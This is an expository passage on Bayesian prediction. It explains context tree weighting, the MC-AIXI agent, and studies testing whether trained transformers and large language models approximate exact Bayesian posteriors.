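A failed check doesn't supply a better hypothesis. Someone has to think of the loose connection, and then decide what weight it should have had before the data suggested it. The exact weight often matters little. If 20 of 40 women test positive, that result is about 440 million times as likely if a loose connection makes the machine report positive at random half the time as it is if the machine works. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, the loose connection ends up with more than 99% of the weight.

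## How can the weights be computed, and do trained networks compute them?

If the doctor adds the loose connection to his list of hypotheses, he has to do one more multiplication per test result. An agent with a billion hypotheses has to do a billion multiplications after every observation. Planning by expectimax requires further computation, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds the agent looks ahead. No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture, so a practical agent needs a smaller model class, ideally one with a faster way to compute the average.

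### Averaging without listing the hypotheses

*Context tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, has such a shortcut. It predicts a sequence of bits, and its hypotheses differ in how far back we have to look to predict the next one. In the simplest hypothesis, every bit is a toss of the same coin. Another has one coin for bits that follow a 0 and another for bits that follow a 1. A third splits further, so that bits after 01 and bits after 11 have separate coins while all bits after a 0 still share one. The recent bits that determine which coin is tossed next are the *context*, and each way of splitting the contexts forms a tree.

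The number of trees grows very quickly with the maximum context length. There are 2 trees when the maximum is one bit, 5 when it is two, 26 when it is three, and more than 200 billion when it is six.

Each coin's bias is also unknown. If a context has so far produced $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator* gives the next bit a probability of

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

of being a 1. This is Laplace's rule with 1/2 added to each count instead of 1. It is also the exact Bayesian prediction under Jeffreys's prior, so averaging over every possible bias takes only two counts. To get the probability of all the bits seen in a context, we multiply the estimator's successive predictions. For three 1s in a row, that is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac56 = \tfrac{5}{16}$.

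Write $\mathrm{KT}_c$ for this product in context $c$, and $0c$ and $1c$ for the two contexts that look one bit further back. The method computes

$$P_c = \tfrac12\, \mathrm{KT}_c + \tfrac12\, P_{0c}\, P_{1c}.$$

The $\mathrm{KT}_c$ term covers the case where the tree stops at $c$ and treats all the bits after $c$ as tosses of one coin, and the product covers the case where the tree splits further. At the maximum depth the tree can't split again, so $P_c = \mathrm{KT}_c$. The value of $P$ at the root, where the context is empty, is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

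Take 0101010, the kind of sequence that Laplace's rule can't learn, and allow contexts of one bit. The first 0 only serves as context, which leaves 101010 to predict. All three 1s follow a 0, and all three 0s follow a 1. With two coins, the probability of these six bits is $\tfrac{5}{16} \times \tfrac{5}{16} = \tfrac{25}{256}$. With a single coin it is only $\tfrac{5}{1024}$. The mixture averages the two:

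$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{5}{1024} + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{25}{256} = \tfrac{105}{2048}.$$

| Bits predicted so far | One coin | Two coins | Weight of "two coins" | Next bit is a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 67% | 67% |
| 1010 | 3/128 | 9/64 | 86% | 79% |
| 101010 | 5/1024 | 25/256 | 95% | 86% |

The one-coin hypothesis is still at 50% in the last row, while the mixture has nearly worked out the pattern.

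With two bits of context, the factors $P_0$ and $P_1$ each become a sum of two terms, one for stopping and one for splitting. Multiplying the two sums gives four terms, one for each combination of choices. Adding the "stop" term at the root gives five terms, one for each of the five trees. The tree with one coin has a prior weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/8 each, since every choice between stopping and splitting halves the weight. At any depth, the expansion has one term per tree, so the recursion averages over all the trees without listing them.

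Each new bit changes the counts only in the contexts that match the most recent bits, and there is one such context for each length. With a maximum depth of 32, the computer updates 33 contexts per bit, one for each length from 0 to 32. The result is an exact average over so many trees that their number has about 760 million digits.

Dominance limits how many bits the mixture loses by averaging over this enormous class. At depth one, the two-coin tree adds 1 bit to the loss. Learning a coin's bias from $n$ tosses adds at most $\tfrac12 \log_2 n + 1$ bits, or 5.5 bits for 512 tosses. If 1,024 bits keep alternating, each coin is tossed 512 times, so the mixture loses at most $1 + 2 \times 5.5 = 12$ bits more than someone who knew the pattern from the start.

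Veness and colleagues adapted the method for an agent by writing each observation and reward as a string of bits. The agent's actions also go into the context, but the agent never updates the counts on them, just as a doctor doesn't treat ordering a biopsy as evidence of cancer.

### Sampling the future

To plan, their agent uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that was already successful in computer Go. Expectimax examines every possible future, while this method samples some of them and averages the rewards. The computer keeps a tree of the histories it has imagined so far and repeats four steps:

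1. Starting from the present, follow the tree by choosing actions and drawing responses at random from the mixture's predictions.
2. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. From there, choose actions at random until the planning horizon.
4. Add up the rewards along the way and use the total to update the average for every action taken within the tree.

When the planner imagines a future, it also has to update the mixture on the imagined responses. Otherwise it would ignore what it could learn along the way, and the first of two mammograms would look worthless. Afterwards it undoes these updates by going through the imagined bits in reverse order.

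In the first step, the search shouldn't always choose the action with the best average, because an action that was unlucky early on might never get another try. Rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and let $T$ be the number of visits to this history and $T_a$ the number of times the search chose action $a$ there. The search picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward of } a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}},$$

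where the constant $C$ controls how widely it looks. Suppose one action has an average of 0.6 after 100 tries and another has 0.5 after 10. With $C = 1$, they score 0.82 and 1.19, so the search tries the second. As the number of samples grows, the averages converge to the expectimax values. If time runs out earlier, the best action found so far is available.

(This bonus only guides the search through imagined futures.)

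### MC-AIXI

Veness and colleagues called the combination MC-AIXI and in 2010 tested it on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one of them, Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. As with the mammograms, one result isn't enough to act on, because after listening once, opening the door more likely to have the gold has an expected reward of −6.5. If a second sound agrees with the first, the probability that the gold is behind that door rises to 97% and the expected reward to 6.7.

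| Problem | Average reward per round | Rounds of experience | Search time per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors, predictable opponent | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Poker with three cards | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

These scores are at or near the optimum. In the poker game, for instance, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the measured 0.06 matches it after rounding. MC-AIXI matched or beat two other learning programs on every problem where they were compared. The tree search mattered most in Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. A simpler planner, which tried each first action and then continued at random, scored −0.97 there.

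The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. It learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when catching them earns a reward.

MC-AIXI needed half a million moves of experience before it played tic-tac-toe well against an opponent that moved at random. Context trees learn separately about each distinct context, so they need a lot of data when the relevant pattern involves many bits. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

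It also explored less well than the Bayes-optimal policy would. The search covered only the next 2 to 12 rounds, so it left out any later benefit of new information. A player with 99 pulls left should try the new slot machine if she gives "every pull pays" a weight above 1%, but a planner that searches only four pulls ahead would require 20%. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random at least 90% of the time at the start of training, and gradually less often after that.

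### Training a network to give the mixture's predictions

There is a way to get the mixture's predictions without computing any weights. Draw a hypothesis $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, generate a sequence from it, and ask a predictor $q$ for the next symbol after some history $x$. Averaged over the hypotheses that could have produced $x$, the next symbol is $a$ with probability $\xi(a \mid x)$, so the expected log loss is

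$$\sum_a \xi(a \mid x) \log_2 \frac{1}{q(a \mid x)} = \sum_a \xi(a \mid x) \log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(a \mid x)} + D\big(\xi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Only the divergence $D$ depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q$ equals $\xi$, so the Bayesian mixture is the predictor with the lowest expected log loss.

Legg's three coins show why. Suppose we train a network on many series of tosses, each from a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed, fair or two-tailed. Among the series that begin with heads, five sixths continue with heads, so to achieve a low loss, the network has to predict heads with probability 5/6 after a first head. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, but we never gave the network any hypotheses or weights for them. The computation happens during training, and afterwards each prediction takes a single pass through the network.

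Statisticians already use this for practical work. The usual way to compute a difficult Bayesian prediction is to draw many samples from the posterior, which can be slow and must be repeated for every dataset. *Prior-data fitted networks* are instead trained once on a huge number of synthetic datasets and then take a real dataset as input. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) show how a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, could compute such predictions for a standard method of fitting curves. They set the network's parameters by hand so that each layer performs one step of a numerical procedure for the mean and variance of the prediction. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

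The two-line proof assumes that training finds the best possible predictor. Kang and colleagues prove that suitable parameters exist in their case, which leaves open whether training finds them. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment in which the exact answer is known.

### Networks against the exact posterior

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers (fewer than 3 million parameters) on such tasks. In one task, a secret code replaces each of 20 symbols with another, and no two symbols share a replacement. There are $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible codes, far too many to memorise. The network is given some symbols with their replacements and must predict the replacement for a new one. Bayes' rule gives equal probability to every replacement that hasn't appeared yet, so after 17 pairs the three remaining ones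 get 1/3 each.

The other main task uses *hidden Markov models*. A machine moves at random between five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its state. The network receives the machine's probabilities at the start and must predict the next symbol from the symbols so far. To do this exactly, it has to keep a weight for each hidden state, update the weights after each symbol, and then account for the machine's next move.

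The networks' predictions diverged from the exact Bayesian ones by about 0.0008 nats for new symbols in the code task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden Markov models. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) The first figure is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time. The network for hidden Markov models had trained on sequences with 20 predictions. On sequences with 50, its error in the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty, was nearly 400 times larger than at the training length but still only 0.03 bits, so it had learned something close to a general procedure.

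Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with three other kinds of network and added a memory task, in which the network receives pairs of symbols and later has to output the partner of one of them.

| Network | Entropy error, secret code | Entropy error, hidden Markov model | Correct recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
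| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward network | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | not reported |

A transformer can look up any earlier symbol directly. Mamba and the LSTM compress the past into a running summary, and Mamba has more control than the LSTM over what goes into that summary. The LSTM did well on the code, where it only had to store which replacements were already taken, but failed when the weights had to move between hidden states.

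These differences depend on more than the type of network. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the almost equally large transformer that Agarwal and colleagues had tuned for hidden Markov models.

The code task is also an easy test of Bayesian weighting. All codes start with the same weight, and each observation either rules a code out or is consistent with it, so the network never has to compare two surviving hypotheses that explain the data unequally well. The hidden Markov models do require such comparisons, but there the network is given the machine's rules and only has to infer its state. Agarwal and colleagues therefore limit their claim to these two kinds of task and exclude general model selection.

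### Which prior does a network learn?

A network trained this way should have the prior of its training data. To test this, we need to know its beliefs about the hypotheses, which its next prediction alone doesn't determine. Suppose one person knows a coin is fair, and another is sure it is either two-headed or two-tailed but thinks the two equally likely. Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. They differ only about what comes later, since the second person expects all the tosses to match.

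Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, therefore let a trained network continue a sequence many times, feeding its own predictions back in as if they were observations. The share of 1s in each long continuation is then a sample from the distribution over the coin's bias that the network's predictions imply. For a network trained on coins with evenly spread biases and given 32 tosses with 5 ones, the samples closely matched the exact posterior.

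They then limited the variety of training tasks. In one experiment, each task was a different linear relationship between some inputs and an output. When they drew eight relationships from a broad distribution and trained the network only on those, its implied prior was concentrated on the eight. On new data from one of them, its implied posterior matched that of a Bayesian who considers only those eight possible. On data from a different relationship, its implied posterior matched neither that Bayesian's nor that of one whose prior is the broad distribution. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network's posterior really differs from both or whether their method of measuring it fails there.

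As the number of training tasks grows, the network behaves more like a Bayesian who uses the broad distribution. Allan Raventós and colleagues had already found this switch in the networks' predictions, and Aswadi and colleagues find it in the implied posteriors too. By the two-line proof, using the broad distribution is an error, because a Bayesian who considers only the training tasks would have a lower expected loss on the training data. During training with 32 tasks, the network first approached the broad posterior and later moved to the narrow one. So even in these simple settings, the prior a network acts on depends on the variety of its tasks and on when training stops.

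The error can be useful when the true hypothesis is missing from the training data. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on rolls from a fixed set of biased dice. When the rolls came from a training die, the network's internal state was close to a weighted average of directions representing the individual dice, and the weights were close to the posterior weights. When the rolls came from a new die, a Bayesian limited to the training dice would become nearly certain that they came from the training die most similar to it. A network trained on enough different dice instead predicted from how often each number had come up, and represented this in a nearly separate part of its internal state.

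Yan and colleagues also tried a case with longer-range structure, in which a string of balanced brackets was scattered among random symbols, and found that internal directions no longer corresponded neatly to posterior weights.

### From toy tasks to large language models

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce a transformer whose predictions are almost exactly Bayesian. They don't show that a large language model does the same with ordinary text, where nobody knows the exact posterior and the training data weren't drawn from a list of hypotheses with known weights. The proof about log loss applies to text in principle, but it describes the best possible predictor. A real model only approximates that predictor, and later training for other goals moves it further away.

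Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether large models contain the internal structures they found in small ones. Yan and colleagues report some similar evidence from one language model that had to work out which persona it was dealing with. The model's internal weights on the personas changed with the evidence much as a posterior would. Even if a network computes the correct average, it may still predict badly. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, points out that the network's last stage may misuse the average, or the average may omit information that the prediction needs. For example, an average over a "two-headed" and a "two-tailed" coin can look the same as a "fair" coin.

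We can still test a large model's beliefs for consistency without knowing the right answer. A Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior, as with the positive and negative mammograms. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this to measure how well a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. If the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already believed, something besides new evidence is also changing its beliefs.

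Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same principle to a model's own answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, to answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. A Bayesian predictor's probabilities may change in a single run, but averaged over many runs they should stay where they started. The model's averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An earlier study by Fabian Falck and colleagues had found violations of this requirement in artificial tasks and concluded that language models aren't Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues consider the violation largely temporary for ordinary questions, though they acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for consistency but doesn't prove it.

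When researchers ask language models for explicit probabilities, more capable models generally follow Bayes' rule more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds this across five families of models trained only to predict text. In games where players must infer hidden information, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models update in a roughly Bayesian way at first but get worse as the interaction goes on.

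The most direct test is in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). A model classifies an invented protein in a simulated laboratory by choosing experiments and revising its probabilities after each result. The names and probabilities are new in every run, so the model can't recall the answer. The researchers compute the exact posterior from the same results for comparison. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but with it, recent models computed the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close even when the posterior had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation.

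A model that writes a program to multiply the weights uses Bayes' rule much as a doctor with a calculator would. This makes it a better scientific assistant, but we learn little from it about whether the network weighs hypotheses when it predicts the next word. In the laboratory task, the researchers also supplied the complete list of protein classes. Their other task was Twenty Questions with any animal allowed, so a complete list was impractical. The model instead kept a short list of candidates and could add new animals between questions, although Bayes' rule has no formula for adding hypotheses.
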